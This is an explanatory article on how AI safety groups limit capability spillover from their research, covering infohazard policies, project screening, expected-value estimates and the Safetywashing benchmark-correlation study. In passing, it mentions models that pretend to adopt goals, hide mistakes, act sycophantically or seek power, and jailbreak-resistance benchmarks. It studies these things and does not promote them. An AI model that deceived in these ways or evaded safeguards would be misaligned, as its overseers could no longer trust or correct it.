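# How AI safety organizations try to avoid advancing AI capabilities

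## How safety research can speed up AI capabilities

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They train models to follow human intentions, try to work out what happens inside them, and test them for dangerous behaviour. They use much the same models, mathematics and hardware as the engineers who make AI more powerful, so each group can easily use the other's findings. A method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Understanding how a neural network stores facts might help an auditor find a hidden goal or help an engineer design a better network.

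Some safety organizations try to limit how much their research advances AI capabilities. They expect disaster if developers learn to build very capable systems before anyone learns to control them, so a safety result that also helps developers build those systems sooner may leave the world no better off. Other researchers also want to prevent that disaster but think these precautions do more harm than the capability advances they are meant to prevent.

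### The terms and where they come from

A *capabilities externality*, or spillover, is a gain in general AI capability that safety research causes as a side effect. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Christiano worked on RLHF as safety research between 2017 and 2020, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. Any usefulness that RLHF added to ChatGPT is a capabilities externality of that research. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work against the charge that it had done more harm than good.

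*Differential progress* means advancing safety faster than capability, so that the gap between them narrows. For example, a group might drop a project on long-range planning in favour of one on detecting when a model is lying. Nielsen (2024) traces an older phrase, "differential technological development", to *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom was responding to people who wanted to slow all technology. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* recounts his argument that technology can both raise and lower risk, so society should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later extended the idea from technologies to knowledge in general. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress*, they argued that work on AI safety should outpace work on AI capability, so that safe superhuman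 AI arrives before any other kind of superhuman AI.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) used low-emission energy as their model, a case where the relative timing of technologies determines how much harm follows. They wrote that the approach can be used only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and they found both "sometimes viable". Foreseeing the effects is the harder of the two for a safety group, since a project's uses outside safety may only appear after other people have started using it.

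Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard, or *infohazard*, as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In AI safety, "infohazard" has come to mean the information itself, particularly information that would speed up AI capabilities, such as a trick that halves the time needed to train a network. Bostrom catalogued types of information hazard but expressly left aside how common these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of open information. Safety groups have argued about those two questions ever since.

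Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the word "infohazard" covered too much. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022), he wanted to keep it for information that harms the person who hears it, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. He settled on *exfohazard* for information that helps the average holder but hurts society if many people have it. His example was the DNA sequence of smallpox, which he could read without harm but would still rather nobody knew. *Can knowledge hurt you?* gives trade secrets and classified military plans as further examples. One reader objected that people in biodefence already used "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense, and both words remain in use. "Exfohazard" is useful for identifying what a group needs to guard, because researchers can safely learn and discuss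 such information among themselves, and the danger begins when it leaves the group.

### Five routes from safety work to capability

The most familiar way safety research can speed up capabilities is through published ideas. Bostrom distinguishes the detailed specification of a dangerous thing from the general idea of it, and he points out that the idea may be all a well-prepared reader needs. Even showing that something is possible makes others more likely to try it and succeed. By that reasoning, a safety paper can advance capabilities even if it omits every training detail. Under its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, the AI safety company Conjecture presumes that both new techniques for training networks faster and theories that would lead to such techniques are infohazards.

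Releasing code and models saves others the work of rebuilding them. Code that trains networks faster is first on Conjecture's list. Competitors who have only the paper must reproduce the result, guess any settings it omits and test whether the method works on larger models. Working code lets them do much of this in an afternoon. A released model can save even more work, since recipients may train it further for purposes the safety group did not intend. The group cannot recall code or a model once others have copied it.

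Firms also learn from rivals by hiring away their employees, Bostrom notes, and they can copy processes and organizational structures that nobody wrote down. A research team's unwritten knowledge includes which approaches failed and which result the team privately believes. This knowledge also spreads through informal talk between groups. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (Ruthenis, 2023) discusses a norm for researchers who hear an idea from a colleague who considers it dangerous. They would keep the idea to themselves unless they already knew it or later discovered it alone. One objection to any such norm, raised in the same discussion, is that a listener who thinks the idea is harmless, or that national policy depends on it, may decide that a promise of secrecy is not worth keeping.

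A safety group can speed up capabilities just by drawing attention to a technique that is already published. Researchers have far more published methods than they can try, so a sign that one is promising may lead them to try it sooner. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard and considers it a mistake to assume that public information can do no further harm. Conjecture considered it hazardous even to reveal that it was using, or was interested in using, a published method for faster training. Concealment can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

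Attention can speed up the whole field as well as a single technique. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes Alexander Berger, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, relaying Michael Nielsen's claim that worry about existential risk from AI helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and so accelerated AI as a whole. Berger did not vouch for the claim, and it is hard to test whether the two companies would have been founded without that worry. If Nielsen is right, warnings about AI risk have unintentionally advanced capabilities more than most technical papers could.

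Finally, safety research can speed up capabilities without a leak. When a safety team works inside a company that sells AI, the company can use the team's methods directly in its products, as OpenAI did with RLHF. Keeping the methods secret doesn't prevent this, and may even help the company by keeping them from its competitors. The definition of an exfohazard also fits this case poorly, because it assumes that whoever holds the information won't use it. A training trick that is harmless at a small nonprofit may not be harmless at a company with a large computing budget and a product to ship.

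### Who controls which route

Universities once did most AI research, including safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety work has moved to AI companies and to nonprofits that have more money and move faster than academic departments. These organizations differ in how they can keep safety research from speeding up capabilities.

An independent nonprofit decides what to publish, what code to release and which techniques to discuss in public. Because it has no product, it has little reason to worry about direct use. It has much less control over staff who leave, and none over what readers do with its published work. In 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal by default. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about openness.

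When a safety team works inside an AI company, the company's confidentiality rules limit what reaches competitors, but the company also decides what to publish and what goes into the product. Capabilities researchers may attend the same meetings as the safety team. The team therefore has its best chance to limit spillover into capabilities work when it chooses what to study, because once a useful method exists, the team may have no say over its use.

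A company founded for safety reasons, such as Anthropic or Conjecture, can in principle influence every way its work might speed up capabilities, because the same leadership sets the research agenda, release policy, terms of employment and product plan. But it also has to bring in money, and if it works at the frontier (the most capable systems at a given time), it has to keep up with rivals. Bostrom considered a similar problem in weapons research. If a leading country can keep secrets for only about one generation of weapons, inventing new generations faster does little to widen its lead and mostly hurries both sides towards more destructive arms. The leader may then do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. He also described the opposite case, in which a leader accepts that its discoveries will leak and relies on a steady stream of new ones to stay ahead.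 Which case fits an AI company depends on how quickly its findings reach others, which outsiders can rarely measure.

Funders influence all the routes indirectly, by choosing which projects begin and attaching conditions to the money. They do no research, so they have no findings of their own to leak. Sandbrink and colleagues name philanthropic research funders among those who could use differential development to set priorities. Funders also affect the attention route more than their small staffs would suggest, because a large grant draws other people's attention to the work it funds and may help start a new company.

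### How much the leaks matter

People who favour strict precautions argue from uncertainty. According to Conjecture's policy, some leaks do little harm and others a great deal, and it is usually unclear in advance which will be which. If so, a researcher's sense that a result is harmless is weak evidence that it is. Leake (2024) went furthest, arguing in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* that practically any insight about AI might be an exfohazard. Leake also argued that building an aligned superintelligence is much harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more resources, are attempting the easier task. On this view, the safety field's small size is a reason for care, because most people who read a published insight would want to use it for capabilities and would be well placed to do so.

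The opposing camp takes the same small size as reassurance. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* Christiano argued that incidental capability gains from safety research should be a small part of total progress, because few people do such research, they are not trying to speed anything up, and extra hands in a crowded field bring diminishing returns. He also put rough numbers on the trade-off, which *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* reproduces:

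- A is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety. He guessed 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one counts.
- B is how much those researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore externalities, as a fraction of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is how many times worse it is to gain a month of capabilities than it is good to gain a month of safety research. He guessed 10.

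If progress is roughly proportional to the number of people working on it, then research that moves safety forward by one month moves capabilities forward by A × B months. The harm, as a fraction of the benefit, is A × B × C. If B is 0.1 and C is 10, this fraction is 0.1 when A is 10% and 0.01 when A is 1%. Spillover would then cancel between 1% and 10% of the good that safety research does, which is worth reducing if doing so is easy but hardly worth seriously weakening the research for.

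The result is sensitive to C. With A and B both at 10%, the harm equals the benefit once C reaches 100. Christiano tied C to how much other useful preparation for AI is under way, since faster capabilities leave less time for all of it, and he expected C to rise as society began to adapt. The calculation is also an average over a whole field, whereas a researcher has to decide about one paper. Christiano allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn his general expectation. *The Security Mindset* tried to adapt the model to single papers by replacing A with the ratio of readers who would use the paper for safety to readers who would use it for capabilities, but concluded that hard numbers were essentially impossible to get.

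People also disagree about how much it matters whether others would have done the same work anyway. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that if others would have developed RLHF regardless, his work achieved nothing for safety, and if they would not have, he is responsible for the capability gains. The reply in the thread was that most scientific work matters because it makes things happen sooner or in a different form, so the work can still have both good and bad effects that someone has to weigh. That seems right, and it makes "somebody else would have published it" a weaker excuse than it sounds, because it reduces the benefit of the work along with the harm.

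Supporters of openness also point to the harm done by withholding research. Conjecture, though cautious, conceded in its policy that sharing makes researchers better at alignment, and that nearly all ideas are valuable because they help other people think, while very few are solutions in themselves. Beginners may be harmed most by holding back. *The Security Mindset* gave advice that its author later largely withdrew, accepting a criticism from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. He wrote that he had been too new to the field to judge which results were dangerous, and that worrying about advancing capabilities had held back his own progress. Other comments on the post described newcomers who were so anxious about accidental harm that they published nothing and gradually left the field.

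The argument that dangerous results are hard to predict works better as a warning than as a guide to action. If nobody can tell dangerous results from harmless ones, a group that wants to be safe has to withhold nearly everything and accept the drawbacks of secrecy even for harmless work. But researchers who can tell them apart even roughly can withhold selectively, which weakens the case for withholding everything. One commenter feared that the safety field had already done major damage by accelerating AI, but agreed that a first paper was unlikely to make much difference. The commenter was worried about researchers with years in the field who had made real progress on building general AI.

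## Screening a project before it starts

*Screening* means judging, before or during a project, how much it is likely to advance AI capabilities as a side effect. Dropping a dangerous project is safest and easiest before work begins, when there is no code to leak and nobody has spent a year on the idea. But screening at that stage is mostly guesswork, because there are no results yet.

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a 2022 collection from a careers charity, contains eleven experts' answers to the related question of whether someone worried about AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. The sixth expert thought that the label "capabilities" was a poor guide to whether a project is good or bad. This expert gave more weight to whether the work removes an obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), whether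 it draws in other people's money and effort, what it does for alignment research, and who will see it.

This expert also suggested how much scrutiny different projects deserve. Students should choose whatever teaches them most, because hardly any student projects end up mattering. Applying machine learning to a practical problem needs little checking. Researchers planning a safety project that might also remove an obstacle to AGI should discuss it with others first, though the expert expected most of those discussions to end with a decision to go ahead. The expert advised against working on such obstacles if the work had neither a clear safety benefit nor careful precautions, even when it would help the researcher's career.

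Researchers word their checks in different ways, but much of what they want to know comes down to four questions.

### Would a capabilities team want the result?

Spillover does harm only if somebody uses the finding, and capabilities teams are the most likely users. The sixth expert worried most about anything that makes it cheaper to train large models that understand the world, such as a better network design, more efficient arithmetic or faster hardware. If a safety team short of computing power looked for a way to train its test models in half the time, engineers at any large AI company would want that method, whatever the team meant it for. A reviewer who asked whether capabilities teams would use the finding would therefore correctly identify the project as capabilities work.

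Asking whether a product team would use the work is a less reliable test for theory. Most theoretical papers have almost no readers, and turning an idea into something that works can take months, so engineers tend to wait for a demonstration. A mathematical account of how minds form abstract concepts would probably pass the test, because no product team has a use for it. But someone trying to invent a new kind of AI might search obscure papers for such an account and recognise its value without a demonstration.

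The question can also count against worthwhile work, such as methods that make a model follow instructions better. The sixth expert argued that these methods make a model more useful without much improving the underlying model's understanding of the world, which many researchers see as the main source of misalignment risk. If that is right, a company's interest is no reason to avoid the work, though it is disputed whether the argument applies to RLHF.

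Asking what the team would do with the result also helps. The eighth expert pointed out that even work that only improves safety can be dangerous if it hides signs of a later problem or encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

### Would it work as well on a system nobody has tried to make safe?

A faster training method works on any network, so the people who train the most networks benefit most. By contrast, a method for checking that a model keeps a particular safeguard during further training is of little use to a developer who never tried to add that safeguard, because there is nothing to check. Benchmark tests can measure part of this difference, but only once a method exists.

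The question can be applied to a proposal called iterated amplification. *What just happened?*, a recent history of how alignment researchers helped advance AI at the largest companies, describes Christiano's argument that if an AI that imitates a person is safe, many such imitators working together might be more capable and still safe. The argument depends on the imitators being safe, but the procedure for combining them doesn't, so it might also make unsafe imitators more capable. A researcher who applies the question to the procedure will therefore place amplification close to capabilities work. The second expert in the 80,000 Hours collection agreed that amplification was closely tied to capabilities work but still thought it worth pursuing, though without high confidence, because a complete solution to AI safety would include areas that mix safety and capabilities. A project that gets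 a worrying answer therefore needs a closer look, but may still be worth doing.

The question works poorly for tools that detect danger. A lie detector for AI models is most useful on a model that nobody has trained to be honest, so a researcher who applied the question literally would reject the detector, along with most audits and tests for dangerous behaviour. For these projects, it makes more sense to ask whether the result gives its user a warning or a more capable model.

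### Is the safety benefit specific or vague?

If a project is likely to advance capabilities, its safety benefit should be definite enough to weigh against that. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* describes how Dane Sherburn, who had trained in the SERI MATS programme for new alignment researchers, chose what to work on. He first asked whether he could tell himself a believable story in which the project reduced existential risk. He preferred to have a rough estimate in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He also asked whether any result he could imagine would change his mind. Sherburn used these checks to pick useful projects rather than to limit capabilities spillover, but they also expose a weak safety case.

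Asking this question would have raised doubts about WebGPT, which OpenAI built around 2021 to let a language model browse the internet. According to *What just happened?*, the safety argument was roughly that models able to look things up would be more honest, and this was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment. The capability gain was concrete, while the safety benefit was a general hope about honesty. OpenAI later reused much of WebGPT's code for ChatGPT, which someone on the team at the time described as "WebGPT minus the Web". This account comes from a critic who joined OpenAI that year and is writing partly from memory, so the team may have had more exact reasons than it gives. Still, anyone could have raised the doubt at the time, before there was a product.

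*What just happened?* argues that the future could go so many ways that a researcher who wants money, prestige or simply to matter can nearly always find a believable scenario in which their project helps. In one popular scenario, faster progress today uses up "overhangs", unused resources that could allow a sudden jump in capability, and so makes later progress slower and safer. People have used this reasoning to defend better algorithms, higher spending and greater public awareness of AI. Each time, they assumed that something else would limit progress later, which becomes less plausible as more of the possible limits disappear. Researchers have less room to change their justification afterwards if they write down in advance which failure the project should prevent and who would use the result.

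Requiring a project to name a specific benefit is unfair to early theoretical work. In 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI described its research as guided by asking what people would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. The research aimed to clear up basic confusions, and researchers doing that can't say in advance how their answers will be useful. This requirement makes their work look as weak as WebGPT, even though it is vague because the inquiry is at an early stage.

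A specific benefit can also be misleading. For example, a method might let developers state exactly what goal they want an AI to have without showing whether a trained AI has adopted that goal or is only pretending. The method would add no capability and its benefit would be easy to describe, but developers who mistook it for a complete solution might build a dangerous system sooner. The researchers could publish a warning about this gap, but that would do little to persuade readers who don't believe AIs will ever pretend.

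### How many people need to know?

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* made "need to know" the default, so staff were to share information only with people who needed it. Before starting a project, a team can ask who would need to know the result, to judge whether it could keep the result private. If five people need a faster training method for their own experiments, they have some chance of keeping it among themselves. The third expert in the 80,000 Hours collection thought such work could be acceptable if the team kept it strictly private, understood the danger and could hold back from deploying an unsafe system. The expert's rule of thumb was not to advance capabilities at all, or to do it in private if it was unavoidable.

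The number of people who need to know about a result is a poor guide to its danger when the result is a safety measure that every developer has to adopt. Suppose someone finds a simple change to training that stops models from hiding their mistakes. It does the most good when every AI company knows about it. A team that treated a large number as a sign of danger would avoid some of the research with the widest benefits.

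Teams can also tell too few people about a project. They tend to include those who need the information to do the work and leave out those who could tell them that the work is a mistake. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses a confidential project that Kwa joined at MIRI in September 2022. Kwa said he would have left it sooner if he had heard an outside researcher's criticisms earlier.

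### Weighing success against spillover

None of the four questions settles a case where a project has both a real safety benefit and a real chance of spillover. For that, a team can compare expected values. Let p_s be the chance that the project leads to a safety success, and V the value of that success. Let p_c be the chance of spillover, and H the harm it would do. The project is worth sharing when

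p_s × V > p_c × H

or equivalently when V is more than p_c/p_s times as large as H.

Kwa's project shows how hard these numbers are to estimate. Soares, who mentored the team, believed that his way of thinking was useful for both alignment and capabilities. The team feared that if its members discussed their work widely, this way of thinking would spread through the alignment field to OpenAI. When a reader later called this an extraordinary thing to believe, a team member gave some very rough estimates. The mindset had perhaps a 15% chance of being useful. If it was useful, it had perhaps a 15% chance of spreading from a careful team and a 50% chance of spreading from a team that talked to lots of people without publishing. The overall chance of spillover was therefore 2.25% for the careful team and 7.5% for the other. Earlier in the project, the team member would have put the chance of usefulness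 at 45%, which makes the overall chances about 7% and 22.5%.

The team had worried about a simpler case, in which sharing its ideas would bring a 15% chance of large spillover whether or not the project succeeded. The team was inexperienced, so its chance of a big success might be low. Let V be the value of a big success and H the harm from a large spillover. If the chance of success was 10%, sharing was worthwhile only if 0.10V > 0.15H, so V had to exceed 1.5H. If it was 1%, V had to exceed 15H. The team member admitted that it is hard to tell 10% from 1% for long shots like this.

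Suppose spillover would do harm H, a success would be worth 5H, and the expected harm from sharing is 0.15H. With a 10% chance of success, the expected benefit is 0.5H, so sharing does more good than harm. With a 1% chance, the expected benefit is only 0.05H, so sharing does more harm than good. The expected benefit and harm are equal at a 3% chance, so a team that can't distinguish 1% from 10% can't tell whether it should share.

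The table adds the team member's other figures for spillover.

| Chance of spillover | V needed if success is 10% likely | V needed if success is 1% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25% (later estimate, careful team) | more than 0.225H | more than 2.25H |
| 7.5% (later estimate, talkative team) | more than 0.75H | more than 7.5H |
| 15% (the fixed case) | more than 1.5H | more than 15H |
| 22.5% (earlier estimate, talkative team) | more than 2.25H | more than 22.5H |

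The required value varies a hundredfold across the table, and averaging the guesses doesn't solve this, because a single optimistic estimate can determine the result. Someone who finds 10% and 1% equally believable should use 5.5%. With a 15% chance of spillover, V then has to exceed about 2.7H, which is much closer to the optimist's 1.5H than to the pessimist's 15H.

The comparison also depends heavily on the assumption that spillover is equally likely whether the project succeeds or fails. Suppose instead that only successful projects can spill over, and that 15% of them do. Then p_c is 0.15 × p_s, and p_s cancels from both sides, so sharing is worthwhile whenever V exceeds 0.15H, however unlikely success is. Before arguing over whether the chance of success is 10% or 1%, a team could therefore ask whether the project would still spill over if it failed. In the MIRI case it might have,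 because the team was worried about a way of thinking that could spread without any finished result.

Kwa came to think that the team had been too cautious. He argued that a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so the team could have worked openly until its results became impressive and then gone private. The third expert had already warned against such plans, saying that teams that intend to go private when it matters usually stop too late, after publishing enough for others to work out their insights. Kwa's plan is safe only if outsiders can't work out the later results from the earlier papers, and the team is poorly placed to judge that in advance.

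The formula compares sharing a project with not having the project. A team that will do the work anyway should count only what sharing changes. On the later estimates, sharing the project widely raises the chance of spillover from 2.25% to 7.5%, an increase of 5.25 percentage points. If V is five times H, outside advice has to raise the chance of success by a little over one percentage point to offset that increase. An inexperienced team might well gain that much from good criticism.

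H is no easier to estimate. The eighth expert noted that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more capabilities researcher would add about 1/6,000 to the field. The ninth replied, in effect, that this average is misleading because the best researchers account for a large share of progress on their own. Both can be right if most projects have a tiny effect and a few have a very large one.

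*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* adds two ratios to the one between safety readers and capabilities readers. One compares how much progress each group would make with the work, and the other compares how much that progress matters. Suppose a paper has one safety reader for every twenty capabilities readers but yields ten times as much progress when applied to safety. If the two kinds of progress matter equally, the product of the ratios is 1/20 × 10, or 0.5. Because this is below 1, the paper does more harm than good. The numbers are guesses, but colleagues who disagree can see which ratio they disagree about.

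### Comparing a project with the rest of the field

Some researchers avoid these estimates by comparing a project with the average of all AI research. They assume that safety and capability both build up over time and that the outcome depends on which reaches some critical level first. Suppose a project adds *a* units of safety and *c* units of capability. Capability then reaches its critical level sooner, so the world loses the safety research it would have done in the extra time. If the rest of the field produces *r* units of safety for every unit of capability, that loss is *r* × *c*. The project helps when *a* is larger than *r* × *c*, meaning that its ratio of safety to capability is higher than the field's.

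This bar is very low because most AI research adds little or nothing to safety, which makes *r* small. If *r* is 0.05, a project that adds ten times as much capability as safety still passes, because its ratio is 0.1. Almost any project with some safety content would pass, including many that a researcher might want to do for other reasons.

The rule also assumes that any unit of safety research can replace any other. Suppose making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years, too few to finish any of the four long pieces, even if the project immediately completes the other 900 person-years of work.

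This toy model comes from *a note about differential technological development*. One reply to the note objected that people who want others to stop such work should explain how much harm it does, not just that it is harmful. The reply also suggested that they would gain more by persuading someone to start work they valued than by persuading someone to drop this kind of capabilities research. It is fair to ask how much harm a project does. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would still leave time for every long piece of safety research, and the same project would look harmless.

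### Deciding not to start

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose alignment research MIRI has funded, decides as early as possible whether to pursue a line of research, and she drops it if she thinks it would increase risk rather than reduce it. She described this practice after MIRI had decided to keep most of its results internal, and said that MIRI's decision had no direct effect on her. This screening lets her publish the vast majority of her remaining work, as far as she has time to write it up. She mostly keeps back early ideas that she hasn't developed. Kosoy has allowed for exceptions, since the implications of a project sometimes become clear only later and dangerous knowledge can be worth having if it stays contained.

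Her rule leaves her few secrets to keep and lets colleagues criticise nearly all her work. But she has to decide whether to start a project when she knows least about where it will lead. The alternative, which MIRI chose, is to do the research first and decide later whether to release it.

Waiting to see a result before deciding whether to publish it can make a project worth starting. Suppose a project is equally likely to produce a result that does 1 unit of good if published or one that does 2 units of harm if it gets out. A team that would publish either result shouldn't start, because the expected value is 0.5 − 1, or −0.5. If the team would publish only the good result and keep the bad one secret, the expected value is 0.5 minus the chance that a secret result leaks. That comes to 0.35 with the 15% chance that Kwa's teammate gave for ideas spreading from a careful team, and 0 with the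 50% chance for a talkative team.

This favours waiting, but it assumes that the team will recognise a bad result and be willing to withhold it. By then its members may have spent a year on the project and need something to show for it. Kosoy's rule avoids the temptation to publish, but it also excludes some good projects that look dangerous at the start.

Neither approach works well if each researcher decides alone. When several people have the same risky idea, the one who thinks it safest is the most likely to go ahead, and that person may have underestimated the risk the most. Talking to a few experienced colleagues first makes such a mistake less likely within an organization, but a less cautious organization with the same idea could still pursue a project that another turned down.

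## Measuring whether a method improves safety or general capability

Once a method exists, its inventors can measure part of the capabilities externality that they could only guess at during screening. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed a worksheet for thinking about this externality and two measurements for testing it. Two years later, both researchers joined a larger study of whether safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, measure anything separate from general capability.

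### The x-risk worksheet

The worksheet has 15 questions, which researchers answer about their own paper. The first eight ask how the work might reduce existential risk ("x-risk") and how well it would hold up in practice. Questions 9 to 14 deal with capability. Two of them need written answers: how the work improves safety more than it improves general capability, and how it might speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer. The other four are boxes to tick if the work:

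- advances a task that capabilities researchers already study;
- helps with a general goal such as prediction, efficiency, planning, helpfulness or following clear instructions;
- improves a skill that general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts in people;
- improves safety along with other capabilities, or as a result of them.

The last question leaves room for doubts and clarifications.

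A tick is a warning, but work that gets one may still be worthwhile. RLHF used to make models more helpful would probably get a tick. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training a model on what users want from everyday tasks can amount to making it more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models.

They also filled in the sheet for several existing papers, including one on adversarial training, which makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on images altered to cause mistakes. They left all four capability boxes blank because the method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training more expensive, so it is unlikely to advance capabilities. They ticked an earlier box, which warns that competitive pressure may stop developers from using a method, because the same drawbacks make companies unlikely to adopt it.

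Researchers fill in the sheet about their own work, so they can justify a favourable answer as easily as they can in screening. This is harder to do with measurements.

### Two measurements for a new method

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure how much their method improves the safety property they care about, and then how it affects a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. A method that raises the safety score without changing the capability score has improved safety relative to capability. If both scores rise, the benefit is less clear, because a more capable model can be safer in some ways and more dangerous in others.

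The paper illustrates this with anomaly detection, where a model flags inputs unlike anything it saw in training. Among ordinary image models, the more accurate ones also tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could improve detection just by building a more accurate classifier. But some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy, and the paper recommends those.

Some researchers talk about improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but this is hard to calculate when both scores change, because nobody knows how many points of anomaly detection make up for one point of ImageNet accuracy. Their more cautious advice is to look for methods that have almost no effect on capability, which avoids having to weigh one score against the other.

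Some researchers argue that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems don't require such models, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway. They are also sceptical of groups that trust their own motives and therefore want to lead AI development. They doubt that any group can reliably keep a large lead, and think that even if one could, additional safety research might reduce risk more.

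### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested safety benchmarks rather than a method. If a safety benchmark mostly measures general capability, a company can train a larger model, get a higher score and advertise the result as progress on safety. The paper calls this "safetywashing".

The researchers started with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. To put the benchmarks on one scale, they standardised each benchmark's scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

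Next, they combined the 12 standardised scores into a single capability score with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum that spreads the models out as much as possible, with the squared weights adding up to one. Benchmarks that correlate more strongly with the others get larger weights. The resulting score, called the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

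Finally, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark. This correlation depends only on how the scores rank the models. A value of 1 means that both scores put the models in the same order, −1 means that the orders are exactly opposite, and values near 0 mean that the orders are barely related. The result, called the benchmark's *capabilities correlation*, measures how closely its scores track general capability.

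The five models below are invented. Each has scores on two capability tests and two safety tests, and a higher safety score means a safer model.

| Invented model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10 | 35 | −1.94 | 30 | 60 |
| Birch | 20 | 55 | −0.69 | 45 | 80 |
| Cedar | 30 | 50 | −0.38 | 40 | 50 |
| Fir | 40 | 70 | 0.88 | 60 | 90 |
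| Oak | 50 | 90 | 2.13 | 70 | 55 |

The average maths score is 30 and the standard deviation is about 14.1, so Oak's standardised maths score is (50 − 30)/14.1, or 1.41. Its standardised knowledge score is 1.60. When there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the first component always gives each test a weight of 1/√2, about 0.71. Oak's capability score is therefore about 0.71 × (1.41 + 1.60), or 2.13.

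If no models tie, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The truthfulness test ranks the models in the same order as the capability score, except that Birch and Cedar swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Someone who saw only the capability scores could predict the truthfulness ranking almost perfectly. For jailbreak resistance, the ability to withstand prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the squared differences add up to 22 and ρ is −0.1. Capability says almost nothing about that ranking.

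### Which benchmarks tracked capability

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. The table gives some of the results for chat models, again scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long passages | 0.89 |
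| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| ANLI | answers language questions written to fool older models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| GCG | resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | doesn't fill gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
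| MACHIAVELLI, power score | avoids seeking power in text adventure games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability. Where they could estimate the computing power used in training, it had similar correlations with benchmark scores, at 0.80 for MT-Bench and 0.92 for QuALITY.

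Benchmarks on the same subject could differ widely in how their scores correlated with general capability. Larger models do better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, but more capable models tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests how a model behaves. ANLI and GCG both test resistance to deliberate attack, yet ANLI scores have a high correlation with capability and GCG scores a slightly negative one. Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety problems are separate from capability. If they are right, the worksheet's tick boxes are weaker evidence than its two measurements.

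Even the formula used to measure a safety property can affect how closely the results track general capability. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, while another measure, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. They differ because the Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error. If a model gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, its calibration error is zero and the second term is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If a weaker model gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, its calibration error is also zero, but the second term is 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model gets a better Brier score even though both are equally well calibrated.

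Ren and colleagues said that WMDP was not prone to safetywashing, because a developer can't improve a model's score by making it more capable. That is true, but WMDP's correlation with general capability (−0.88) is about as strong as QuALITY's (0.89). Unless a developer specifically tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, its WMDP score mostly reflects its general capability, with more capable models scoring worse.

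### Results on more recent models

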